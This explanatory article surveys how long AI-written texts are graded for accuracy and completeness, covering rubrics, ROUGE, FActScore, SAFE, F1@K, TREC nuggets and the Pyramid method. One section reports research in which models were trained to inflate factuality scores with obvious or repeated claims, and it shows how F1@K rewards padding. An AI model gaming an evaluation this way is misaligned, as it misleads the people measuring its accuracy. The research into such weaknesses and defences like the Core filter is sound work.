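# Grading long AI-written texts against checklists of required facts

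## How a long answer is graded against a checklist

One common way to evaluate a long text written by a language model, such as a biography, research report or encyclopaedia article, is to grade it against a rubric, which is a list of facts the text must state and other requirements it must meet. For a biography, the list might include the year of birth, the discovery that made the person known, and a source for every quotation. A judge decides whether the text meets each item. The judge can be a person but is usually another language model, because people are slower and more expensive. A fixed rule then turns the judge's decisions into a score.

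A program can grade a short answer without a checklist. If the question is when Charles Darwin was born, it can compare the model's answer with "1809". Longer tasks have no answer key of this kind. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of test tasks for AI research tools, gives the example of a request to analyse the environmental, economic and political factors behind renewable energy in Asia. Two good reports on that subject could include different facts, in a different order, and have hardly a sentence in common.

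Most long texts contain both true and false statements, so it doesn't help to judge the whole text as one or the other. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FACTSCORE* that biographies written by ChatGPT averaged 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and that 40 percent of the sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information it did not.

### Why scores based on shared words failed

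At first, researchers still graded long answers against an answer key. They collected long answers that people had written and measured how many words a model's answer shared with these references. The best-known scores of this type belong to the ROUGE family. One of them, ROUGE-L, is based on the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

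Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tested ROUGE-L on questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. An "answer" that just repeated the question five times scored 20.0 on the validation questions, ahead of two existing question-answering systems at 16.1 and 18.5, though on a separate test set it beat only one of them. The team's own system scored 24.4, higher than the longest human answers, which scored 21.2 against the other human answers. But when volunteers compared the system's answers with human ones, they chose the human answer 68 percent of the time and the system's 14 percent.

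When an answer is graded by the words it shares with reference answers, copying the question earns points, because a good answer usually contains the question's nouns. A longer text also has more chances to match something. A good answer, however, need not resemble any of the references. Asked "What causes traffic?", one writer might describe a wave of braking cars and another might blame a shortage of lanes. Counting shared words is also a poor way to detect factual errors, since a biography with the wrong year of birth can differ from a correct one by a single word.

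Newer scores, some of which compare meanings instead of words, did not fix the problem. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, tested 12 automatic scores against human choices between pairs of answers, including choices by experts hired in seven fields. ROUGE agreed with the experts 58 percent of the time, while always picking the longer answer agreed with them 68 percent of the time. Only one automatic score did better, at 69 percent. It came from a version of GPT-3 that the team had trained on human preferences. The experts agreed with each other about 80 percent of the time.

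Xu and colleagues also asked the experts to explain their choices. In a sample of 50 explanations, the experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and treated completeness as decisive 12 times. In a sample from non-expert annotators on an earlier project, the counts were 20 and 6. The comparison is rough because the two groups judged different questions, but it supports Xu and colleagues' recommendation to assess properties such as factuality and completeness separately instead of computing one overall score for a long answer. A rubric is one way to do that.

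### What goes into a rubric

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how rubrics are used with language models, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing what a model produces. Each criterion is one line of the rubric, such as "states the year of birth". It should be independent of the other lines, and a second evaluator should be able to repeat the check. Some criteria are graded on a scale, such as clarity from one to five. A rubric is a checklist if every criterion is answered yes or no.

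The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) requires each of its criteria to describe a single requirement. Many published checklists contain bundled criteria, which join several separate demands. For example, *Dr. Bench* (2025), a collection of 214 report-writing tasks, includes a checklist for grading advice on how to adopt a stray cat. A report earns one of the points by naming at least two diseases and two parasites that people can catch from a cat, with causes, routes of transmission and a citation. If a report names all four but cites nothing, it is hard for the judge to decide whether to award the point.

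Many criteria check for a required fact, which is a fact the evaluator says a complete answer must contain. In *Dr. Bench*, a report on the history of QUIC (a protocol for sending data over the internet) earns one point for stating that Google originally proposed QUIC and two points for stating that the technical standard RFC 9002 covers loss detection and congestion control. Each task has at least eight such criteria of its own, worth 30 points in all.

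A rubric can also cover structure and length. *Dr. Bench* applies a general list of 48 criteria, worth 73 points, to every report. A report gets two points for having an introduction, a body and a conclusion, one for using headings and subheadings, and one for placing citations in the body and not only at the end. *Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes 39 criteria from Wikipedia's guidelines for its writers. For example, an article must open with a summary and give each major subtopic its own section. Another of the 39 criteria rules out unnecessary detail, and Sharma and colleagues allow criteria that subtract points for verbosity.

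A report can include the right section but fill it badly, so form and content are not always easy to separate. *DEER* (2025), another set of tests for AI-written reports, deals with this by labelling each of its 101 rubric items either "coverage" or "quality".

### Precision and recall in a worked example

Evaluators in this field often use two measures, precision and recall. Precision measures how accurate a text is. Evaluators split the text into claims, which are short statements of fact that can each be true or false on their own, and look up every claim in a source. Precision is the share of claims that the source supports. Recall, also called completeness, is the share of the required facts that the text states. Evaluators measure it by looking for each fact on the checklist in the text.

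*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) uses both measures. For recall, its judge, a language model, counts a fact only if a careful reader who had nothing but the text's claims would be confident that the fact was true. A text that is merely compatible with the fact gets no credit.

In an invented example, a model writes a short biography of a botanist named Ines Halvorsen. The evaluator takes eight required facts from a reliable archive about her.

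| Required fact | What the biography has | Does it state the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1871 | Born in 1871 | Yes |
| Born in Bergen | Born in Bergen | Yes |
| Studied in Uppsala | Studied in Uppsala | Yes |
| Joined an expedition to Patagonia | Joined the expedition | Yes |
| Taught in Copenhagen | Taught in Copenhagen | Yes |
| Described a new genus of moss | Nothing | No |
| Founded a public herbarium | Nothing | No |
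| Died in 1943 | Died in 1934 | No |

The biography contains 20 claims. The archive supports 15 of them: the five required facts in the table and ten smaller details, such as the name of the expedition's ship. It contradicts two, the year of death and a statement that Halvorsen had four brothers (she had two). The remaining three are unverifiable claims, which the archive neither supports nor contradicts. According to the biography she kept a grey pony, disliked coffee and hummed while pressing flowers. The scores are therefore:

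Precision = supported claims ÷ all claims = 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75

Recall = required facts stated ÷ all required facts = 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625

This calculation counts the pony, the coffee and the humming against the text as if they were errors. Evaluators differ on whether to do this.

The moss genus and the herbarium are omissions, required facts that the text does not state. The year of death is both an omission and a contradiction, a claim that the source shows to be false, so this one mistake lowers both scores. Recall alone would not distinguish a missing fact from a wrong one. When Wang and colleagues measure how many facts from a Wikipedia article a model's version contains, both score zero. They report conflicts separately partly for this reason.

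The wording of a criterion matters here. "Mentions the year of death" would let the Halvorsen biography pass, while "states that she died in 1943" would not. The gap between the two can be very large in practice. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, had 11 models produce specialist documents such as summaries of legal cases and clinical notes. The models wrote something relevant to more than 67 percent of the items on the checklists. But when a judge compared the content of each item with a reference document, the best model averaged only 26.8 percent on F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is low if either of them is low. (The F1 of the Halvorsen biography, taking the two figures above, would be 0.68.)

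The evaluator also has to choose an aggregation rule, which turns the verdicts on single criteria into one score. If all eight facts count equally, the biography gets 0.625. An evaluator who thinks a botanist's biography should be mostly about botany might give the genus and the herbarium three points each and the other facts one point each. The biography then gets 5 points out of 12, or 0.42. If every criterion must pass, it fails. Some evaluators also use a veto. Under the criteria in the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report*, for example, a factual error in a text on a serious subject such as news or history leads to automatic rejection. The judge's verdicts are the same in all of these cases, so a score means little to someone who does not know which rule produced it.

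### High on one measure, low on the other

A model can raise its precision by writing less, but its recall may fall. A two-sentence life of Halvorsen with three claims, all true, has a precision of 1.0, but if it states only two of the eight required facts, its recall is 0.25. Writing more can raise recall and lower precision. A rambling version with 60 claims might state all eight required facts, for a recall of 1.0, but if half of its claims are wrong, its precision is 0.5.

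Real models show a milder form of this. Jafari and colleagues compared six of them on 200 prompts covering a wide range of topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made the most claims, about eight per required fact, and had the highest recall (44.4 percent) and the lowest precision (28.6 percent). GPT-4o mini made about five claims per required fact, with recall less than two points lower and precision ten points higher. The other models showed no clear trade-off, so writing more does not reliably make an answer more complete.

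The contrast is more informative than the absolute numbers. Jafari and colleagues counted a claim as supported only if the documents they had retrieved for that prompt supported it, and those documents neither supported nor contradicted most of the claims that failed. A true claim can fail such a test because the search missed the right page. Precision is always measured against some source, so figures from different set-ups are hard to compare.

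Wang and colleagues found a similar split among deep research agents, programs that search the web over many steps and then write a report. They asked the agents for articles on 100 subjects and compared the results with Wikipedia articles that had passed the site's quality review. An agent running on GPT-5 did well on citations, with the cited pages supporting 68 percent of its statements, but it covered only 21 percent of the facts in the Wikipedia articles. Google's agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best coverage, at 31 percent, but its cited pages supported 42 percent of its statements. Stronger models have since appeared, so these results are better evidence about the measures than about what AI can do now.

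Which of the two agents is better depends on the reader. Someone checking a few facts before a meeting may not mind omissions, but someone relying on the article as their only account of a subject probably will.

### Four answers to what a grade should measure

Evaluators grade long texts in four main ways. Some check every claim the text makes, as Min and colleagues do with FActScore, and would give the Halvorsen biography 0.75. Others check every fact the text ought to contain, and would give it 0.625. Others have experts write criteria and decide how many points each is worth, as 262 physicians did for HealthBench, a test of medical answers. A botanist writing such a rubric might give the moss genus five points and the birthplace none. Others use pairwise comparison, in which a judge reads two texts and says which is better instead of scoring each one separately, so the Halvorsen biography's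 result would depend on the text it was compared with.

Evaluators often combine these methods. *Dr. Bench* takes a weighted average of the scores for task-specific content and general report quality. Wang and colleagues count the facts that an article shares with its Wikipedia counterpart, check the article's statements against their citations, and have a judge choose between the two articles on each of the 39 writing criteria.

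On the criteria for broad coverage, the judge preferred the articles by Google's newer agent, running on Gemini 3 Pro, to the human ones 67 percent of the time. Yet those articles contained only 29 percent of the facts in the human versions. Both findings can be correct because the coverage criteria assess whether an article deals with the main aspects of its subject and stays on topic, whereas the list of facts from a single Wikipedia article often contains more than a hundred statements.

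## Checking every claim the text makes

The main advantage of checking every claim is that nobody has to write a list of required facts first. An evaluator with a source and a way to split text into claims can grade a biography of anyone or a report on any subject. Checking every claim also catches errors in facts that a list doesn't name. In the Halvorsen example, the biography gives her four brothers instead of two. A judge who checks every claim will notice this error, but one who works through the list will not, because none of its eight facts concerns her family.

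Errors that nobody anticipated can do a lot of harm. A model drafting a legal brief may cite a court decision that doesn't exist, and no checklist could name every decision it might invent. *GauntletScore* (2026), which presents an automatic fact-checker, cites a public database of court cases involving AI-fabricated or suspect content, with 2,292 entries as of November 2026.

### How FActScore works

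Min and colleagues tested their method on biographies because these consist mostly of specific statements that a reader can look up. They chose 183 people from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, across four world regions and five levels of fame. They then gave InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI the same prompt, "Tell me a bio of", followed by the person's name. Only PerplexityAI could search the web. If a system declined to answer about someone, that person did not count towards its score.

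InstructGPT split each biography into claims, one sentence at a time, and human annotators corrected the result. They split claims further in 18 percent of cases and merged them in 34 percent. A second group of annotators, freelancers with experience in fact-checking, then gave every claim one of three labels:

- "Supported" means that the English Wikipedia backs the claim.
- "Not-supported" covers claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims on which it has no evidence.
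- "Irrelevant" covers claims that have nothing to do with the prompt, such as the acting career of William Estes in a biography of John Estes. It also covers claims that build on an earlier unsupported one.

A system's FActScore is the average precision of the biographies it agreed to write, with Wikipedia as the source:

FActScore(M) = average of f(y) over all prompts that M answers

Here M is the system and f(y) is the precision of its biography y. Irrelevant claims stay in the total, so they lower the score as much as unsupported ones do.

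The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Wikipedia biographies come fairly close to meeting the first and last assumptions. When two annotators labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88 to 96 percent of the claims, depending on which system wrote it. The second assumption is harder to defend, because it gives the name of Halvorsen's ship the same weight as her year of death.

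The results from 2023 were as follows.

| System | FActScore | Claims per biography | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 26.3 | 0.5% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 34.7 | 14.2% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 40.8 | 9.3% |

These systems are long out of date, but their precision fell as subjects became more obscure, and that pattern has lasted. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the most obscure, and PerplexityAI's fell by half even though it could look people up. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a study of encyclopaedia articles that language models wrote from memory, found a similar decline, from 94 percent to 56 percent. However, the share of claims that the checkers found to be false stayed below 2 percent. The rest of the decline came from claims that the available sources could not settle, which the "not-supported" label does not distinguish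 from false ones.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia page and asks a language model whether each claim is true. For each of the three systems, at least one variant of this method came within two percentage points of the human score. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's claims without the passages, it overestimated the score by almost 40 points.

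A judge can get the total score right while misjudging individual claims, because wrongly accepting five claims and wrongly rejecting five others cancel out. The variant that came closest to the human score for ChatGPT's biographies missed it by only 0.4 points, but it was worse at finding unsupported claims than another variant that missed by 6.8. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested two automatic judges on single claims from Min and colleagues' data and found that they were right 83 and 84 percent of the time. That may be good enough to rank systems, but it is less useful to a writer who wants to know which sentences to correct.

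### Searching the web with SAFE

The automatic version of FActScore checks each biography against only one Wikipedia page. The page on the actor Lanny Flaherty does not mention who directed *The Devil's Advocate*, so a checker that relies on it rejects the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed it. The page on the film would have confirmed the claim.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced LongFact, a set of questions that covers more than biographies, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks the answers against Google Search. GPT-4 wrote the LongFact questions, each about a specific object or concept within a given topic (*Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, 2024).

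SAFE first splits the answer into claims. A language model then rewrites each claim to make sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title, and removes claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, the model writes a search query and reads the results, repeating this five times by default. It then decides whether the results support the claim.

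Checking every claim takes a lot of time. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared SAFE and FActScore with their own method, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only if Wikipedia does not support the claim. Three annotators with full internet access labelled 786 claims from biographies, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

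| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (automatic) | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

BAFE's lead over SAFE may not hold for other subjects, because BAFE's designers ran the comparison and biographies suit a method that starts with Wikipedia. The gap between FActScore and the other two is easier to explain, because people who can search the whole internet can confirm claims that a single page leaves out.

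A newer checker, *EAVer* (2026), saves time by skipping some searches. It groups claims about the same person or thing, rates its confidence in each claim, and searches only if a group contains a low-confidence claim. It risks accepting a false claim that it rated with high confidence.

### F1@K and the reward for length

Precision gives a model no credit for writing a fuller answer. When Min and colleagues ran their automatic version on a larger set of models, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, although GPT-4 made about 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT 37. Evaluators who use LongFact therefore often report a score called F1@K, which also rewards the number of supported claims. If S is the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones, then:

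P = S ÷ (S + N)

R = min(S ÷ K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

The evaluator chooses K, the number of supported claims that earns full marks for R. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 64, and *FactAlign* (2024) uses 100. The score keeps a very short text from rating highly just because its few claims are true. An answer with two claims, both true, has a precision of 1.0 but an F1@64 of only 0.06.

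It does less well with long texts that contain many errors. In this example, K is 64:

| | Supported | Unsupported | P | R | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter text | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Longer text | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

The longer text scores higher, although it has four times as many unsupported claims. As long as S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to 2S ÷ (S + N + K), so adding claims raises the score whenever the share of them that is supported exceeds half the current score. The shorter text scores 0.58, so extra claims would raise its score if more than about 29 percent of them were supported. A model could therefore improve that score by adding two unsupported claims for every supported one.

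The ranking of these two texts also depends on K. The shorter one scores higher when K is below 40, the longer one scores higher when K is above 40, and they tie at 40. An evaluator might have good reasons to want 64 supported claims in a text about a large country, but there seems to be little reason to require as many in a text about a minor poet.

R also differs from recall against a checklist, because any supported claim counts toward R. Sixty true statements about Halvorsen's luggage would give an R of 0.94 even if none mentioned botany. *VeriFact* (2025) instead measures recall against a set of reference facts.

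The test instructions also encourage longer answers. *FactAlign* follows SAFE in adding to every prompt a request for as many details and examples as possible, so the results are a poor guide to how much a model would write without that request.

### How splitting changes the score

All of these scores depend on what counts as a single claim. Min and colleagues give the example of a sentence listing three television programmes in which the performer Ylona Garcia supposedly appeared. Wikipedia supports only one of the appearances, so precision would be one in three if each programme counted as a separate claim.

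The annotators' list, however, has eight claims. Four are supported: that Garcia has appeared in various shows, that she appeared in *ASAP*, what the letters stand for, and that *ASAP* is a television show. The two false appearances are not supported, and the annotators marked the other two claims, that those programmes are television shows, as irrelevant. Precision for the same sentence is now four in eight.

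Differences like this may even out over many ordinary texts. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scored biographies by Mistral 7B, a small open model. The biographies scored 54.0 percent with FActScore's usual instructions for splitting text into claims and 53.9 percent with a version that produces smaller claims. But when the researchers trained the model to write vague biographies full of obvious statements, the scores were 83.0 and 75.9 percent.

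Splitting a text into claims can also lose information. *VeriFact* argues that existing methods produce incomplete claims and often miss facts that take more than one sentence to state. If one sentence describes a drought and the next describes a war it caused, a checker might confirm that both events happened but not that the drought caused the war. This is less of a problem for biographies than for explanations, because most sentences in a biography can be checked on their own.

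Evaluators also have to decide which statements not to check. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) skips opinions, advice and other statements that nobody could verify. Researchers can test claim extraction separately from claim checking with FastFact-Bench, which *ElementCheck* (2026) describes as 400 long answers with human corrections to the extracted claims and human verdicts on them.

### Obvious and repeated claims

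A biography of Joe Biden can get a perfect FActScore by repeating ten times that he is a human. Jiang and colleagues showed that a model can learn this sort of trick from very little material. They wrote sample biographies for five people, some with obvious statements and others with repeated ones, and used them to generate training examples for Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019.

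Mistral's FActScore rose from 54.0 percent to 83.0 percent with obvious statements and to 78.0 percent with repetition. GPT-2 reached 82.2 percent with obvious statements, although it has far less information about the people. It scored only 35.4 percent with repetition, probably because a model needs at least one true fact about a person to repeat.

Jiang and colleagues proposed a filter called Core, which sits between splitting and checking. It works as follows:

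1. It discards claims that do not follow from the sentence they came from.
2. It compares the remaining claims in pairs. If one claim implies another, it keeps at most one of them. "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11" implies "Michael Collins was a pilot", so the two cannot both count.
3. It gives each claim a weight according to how surprising it is, given statements that are true of almost anyone in the same kind of text, such as "this person exists". The weight is −log P(claim | obvious statements), so a claim that is nearly certain to be true gets a weight close to zero.
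4. It selects the set of claims with the highest total weight that satisfies these conditions. Only those claims go to the checker.

With Core, Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 49.6 percent, the obvious ones 36.2 and the repetitive ones 21.9. GPT-2's obvious biographies fell below 1 percent. The filter also lowers the scores of some honest texts. Mistral's ordinary medical answers, which Jiang and colleagues checked with SAFE, dropped from 83.4 to 71.3 percent. Core relies on other models to decide whether one statement implies another, so their mistakes affect the scores.

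Core does not turn precision into a measure of completeness, so a very short text can still score well.

### Why longer texts are less precise

Precision falls as texts get longer, even without any tricks. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and kept everything else the same. Precision was 94.5 percent at about 100 words, 92.2 at 200 and 90.5 at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects from LongFact, it fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent over the same range. The drop is modest, but if the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography would contain more than eight times as many errors as a 100-word one.

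Min and colleagues had already seen that later parts of a biography were less accurate. They suggested that models put well-known information first and that early mistakes lead to later ones. Zhao and colleagues tested the second idea by changing a fact in the opening sentence, such as a date of birth, and letting GPT-4o continue. The precision of the remaining sentences was almost the same after a false opening (91.2 percent) as after the original one (90.8 percent). An unsupported claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported, but the effect soon disappeared.

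Another possibility was that models become less accurate because they have more text to keep track of. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked models for a section on a person's early life, followed by 200 words on their career. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words changed the precision of the second by only a quarter of a point.

The amount the model had to write about one topic did matter. GPT-4o's precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when it wrote 200 words on each of two topics than when it wrote 400 words on one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then turns to less reliable details. The experiments cover only GPT-4o, and nobody can observe this process directly, but the explanation fits the results better than the alternatives do.

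This makes it risky to compare the precision of models that write at different lengths. A model that stops after 100 words may look more accurate than one that would have been just as accurate at that length but wrote more.

### Precision in 2025 and 2026

The best models now make few errors on the older questions. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 listed the claims in each answer and then checked them in batches of ten with a web browser. With web access, the GPT-5 model that reasons before answering had error rates of 0.7 to 0.8 percent on LongFact and 1.0 percent on FActScore biographies, while the rates for o3's own answers were between 4.5 and 5.7 percent (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*). Without web access, the error rates on biographies were 3.7 percent for GPT-5 and 24.2 percent for o3 (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*).

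These numbers are not directly comparable with the 58.3 percent that ChatGPT scored in 2023, because this checker could use the whole web and not just Wikipedia. Still, the improvement is far too large for that difference to explain all of it. Small differences between current models are less informative. When OpenAI tested a similar grader on real ChatGPT conversations, it agreed with people on only 75 percent of claims, although OpenAI's own review suggested that the grader was often right when they disagreed.

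Errors were more common in those real conversations. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives an error rate of 4.5 percent for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 12.7 percent for o3. It also gives the number of correct claims per response, which helps show whether a model has become more accurate by writing less. That number fell only from 7.7 for o3 to 7.2 for GPT-5. The faster version of GPT-5 had an error rate about a quarter lower than GPT-4o's, but it made 5.9 correct claims per response, compared with 6.8 for GPT-4o.

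Evaluators have responded to high scores by looking for harder questions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FACTORY*, had people review more than 10,000 prompts, partly because LongFact contains faulty ones. One LongFact prompt asks about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494, before the United States existed. Human checkers then judged claims by six leading models of the time, all with access to retrieved documents. Precision was about 90 percent on LongFact, 75 percent on FACTORY and 60 percent on its hardest 421 prompts. Chen and colleagues had kept prompts on which models did badly, so the last two figures are a poor guide to how often models make mistakes in general.

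OpenAI took a similar approach for *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), testing its models on fact-heavy prompts, conversations in which users had reported errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60 percent lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates do not reflect normal use.

Results from late 2026 still vary with the task. On a leaderboard for summaries of supplied documents, which *GauntletScore* cites, hallucination rates in October ranged from 6.5 to 19.2 percent for the latest models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), four models explained their guesses about who had written a set of peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Argon checked 5,477 of the outside facts the models mentioned and found support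 for 94.8 percent. Argon was one of the four, so it graded some of its own claims.

Some benchmarks now combine a check for errors with a check for missing facts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions about images. A response passes only if it covers the essential facts on a human-written list and does not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. One description of a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it gave the wrong colour and position for the artist's signature. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7 percent of its responses and covered the essential facts in 59.9 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided contradictions in 58.8 percent and covered the essential facts in 67.7 percent. Fewer than half of each model's responses passed both checks.

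## Listing the facts a complete answer must contain

A text can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out what its reader most needs. Suppose a model writes an information sheet that gives the right dose and storage temperature for a medicine and the year it went on sale, but doesn't mention that people with kidney disease should not take it. A judge who checks every claim will find nothing wrong, so the sheet's precision is 1.0.

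Readers are also less likely to notice an omission than an error. Someone who doubts a date can look it up, but a reader who has never heard of the kidney warning has no reason to look for it. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that a model may also read several sources that disagree and report only one side. Every claim then has a source, but the answer as a whole is misleading.

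Omissions also seem to be more common than contradictions. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, and the best one left out 29 percent of the content they looked for and contradicted 4 percent.

Recall cannot be measured without a list of required facts, which F1@K does not use. Researchers were already working on how to decide what goes on such a list almost twenty years before ChatGPT.

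### Nuggets and the length allowance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a series of evaluations called the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). In 2003, TREC began grading answers to questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?", which have no single correct answer. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes the trial run, in which eight systems answered 25 questions.

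For each question, a human assessor read all the responses and a definition written by the question's author, then made a list of "nuggets". A nugget is a fact that the assessor can mark as present or absent in a response. The assessor then decided which nuggets were vital, meaning that a good answer had to contain them. The others, which later evaluations call "okay", were welcome but not necessary. Finally, the assessor marked which nuggets each response contained.

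Recall was then easy to calculate, but precision was not. In an earlier trial, assessors had found it unworkable to count all the facts in a response. Voorhees asks how many there are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". Using recall alone was no solution, because a system could get a perfect score by returning the entire document collection. The organisers therefore used length as a rough substitute for precision. Each response had an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for every nugget it contained, whether vital or okay:

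R = vital nuggets in the response ÷ all vital nuggets

P = 1 if the response is within its allowance, otherwise allowance ÷ length

F = (β² + 1) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

The number β sets how much more recall matters than precision. With β = 1 the formula gives the ordinary F1 score. The trial used 5, a value that Voorhees calls arbitrary, and TREC used 3 in 2004.

One of the questions was "Who is Christopher Reeve?" The assessor listed three vital nuggets (his acting, accident and treatment) and three okay ones, including his activism on spinal cord injuries. One system's response covered the acting, the accident and the activism. Its recall was 2/3, because only vital nuggets count towards recall, and its allowance was 300 characters, because all three nuggets it covered count towards the allowance. The response had about 170 characters, so P was 1 and F was 0.68.

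Okay nuggets are useful because they let an assessor accept a detail without requiring it. The detail doesn't count toward recall, but it raises the length allowance. The length penalty, however, was very weak. If the Reeve response had contained the same nuggets in 600 characters, P would have dropped to 0.5 but F only to 0.66. With β = 1, F would have dropped from 0.80 to 0.57.

Two people won't write identical lists, but this may have little effect on how systems rank. In the trial, two assessors judged every question separately. Their average scores differed, but they ranked the eight systems in the same order except for one pair with almost equal scores. In larger evaluations, small differences between systems were less reliable. Voorhees reports in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that two systems had to differ by 0.1 for 95 percent confidence in a test with 50 questions,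 and few systems in 2003 were that far apart. In 2004, some groups submitted the same answers twice. One pair of identical submissions received different scores on 12 of 64 questions, although their averages differed by only 0.012.

### Weighting facts by how many people mention them

The split between vital and okay nuggets depends on one assessor's opinion. The Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau (2004) describe in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, uses several people's summaries to measure importance without asking anyone to rate it. Each person summarises the same documents, and annotators then break the summaries down into facts, which *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) describes as concise sentences written by people. The weight of a fact is the number of summaries that contain it. Usually only a few facts appear in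 every summary and many appear in just one, which gives the pyramid its shape.

Pyramid score = total weight of the facts in the summary ÷ highest total weight possible with the same number of facts

Suppose four people each write a short biography of Ines Halvorsen, the invented botanist. All four mention the moss genus, three mention the herbarium, two mention Patagonia, two mention Copenhagen and one mentions Bergen. A model's version contains the genus, Patagonia and Bergen, so its total weight is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The best possible total for three facts is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, so the score is 7 ÷ 9, or 0.78.

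A version with the genus, the herbarium and Patagonia would score 1.0, and so would one with Copenhagen in place of Patagonia. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007) emphasise this property in *The Pyramid Method* because summaries with different content can be equally good. If every fact on the list were compulsory, at least one of these two versions would lose marks.

However, a summary that mentions only the moss genus also scores 4 ÷ 4 = 1.0. An evaluator can prevent this by always dividing by the best total for a summary of average size. The four human versions contain three facts on average, and the best total for three facts is 9, so the one-fact summary would score 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44.

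Two other problems are harder to fix. Several people have to write a summary for every item in the test, which is expensive. And a fact's popularity among the writers is not quite the same as its importance. If only one of four writers knows that a medicine is dangerous for people with kidney disease, that fact gets the lowest possible weight.

### Automatic nuggets at TREC 2024

TREC returned to nuggets in 2024 to evaluate retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The test had 301 queries from Bing's search logs, and answers could be up to 400 words long. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, used language models to do the assessors' work:

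1. A model selects passages that are related to the query.
2. GPT-4o reads the passages and keeps updating a list of up to 30 short facts, removing repetition and putting the most important first.
3. GPT-4o labels each fact vital or okay, and the 20 most important stay on the list.
4. GPT-4o compares an answer with up to ten facts at a time and decides whether the answer supports each one fully, partly or not at all.

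The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. It has no length allowance, but the 400-word limit stops systems from winning by returning everything.

NIST's assessors also graded 45 sets of answers on 56 of the queries by hand, so that the automatic scores could be compared with human ones. For 36 queries, the assessors edited a list of facts that GPT-4o had drafted, which took about an hour per query. For the other 20, they wrote the list themselves, which took about two and a half hours per query.

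Pradeep and colleagues compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The fully automatic ranking had a tau of 0.887 with the ranking based on edited lists and 0.727 with the one based on lists people wrote from scratch. If there are no ties, the fully automatic ranking agreed with these rankings on about 94 and 86 percent of pairs, respectively.

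The lower figure is partly due to having fewer queries. When Pradeep and colleagues used only 20 of the queries with edited lists, tau was 0.826. They suggest the rest of the gap might be due to anchoring, since people who edit a draft tend to stay close to it. If so, the higher figure overstates how well GPT-4o can replace an assessor who writes a list from scratch.

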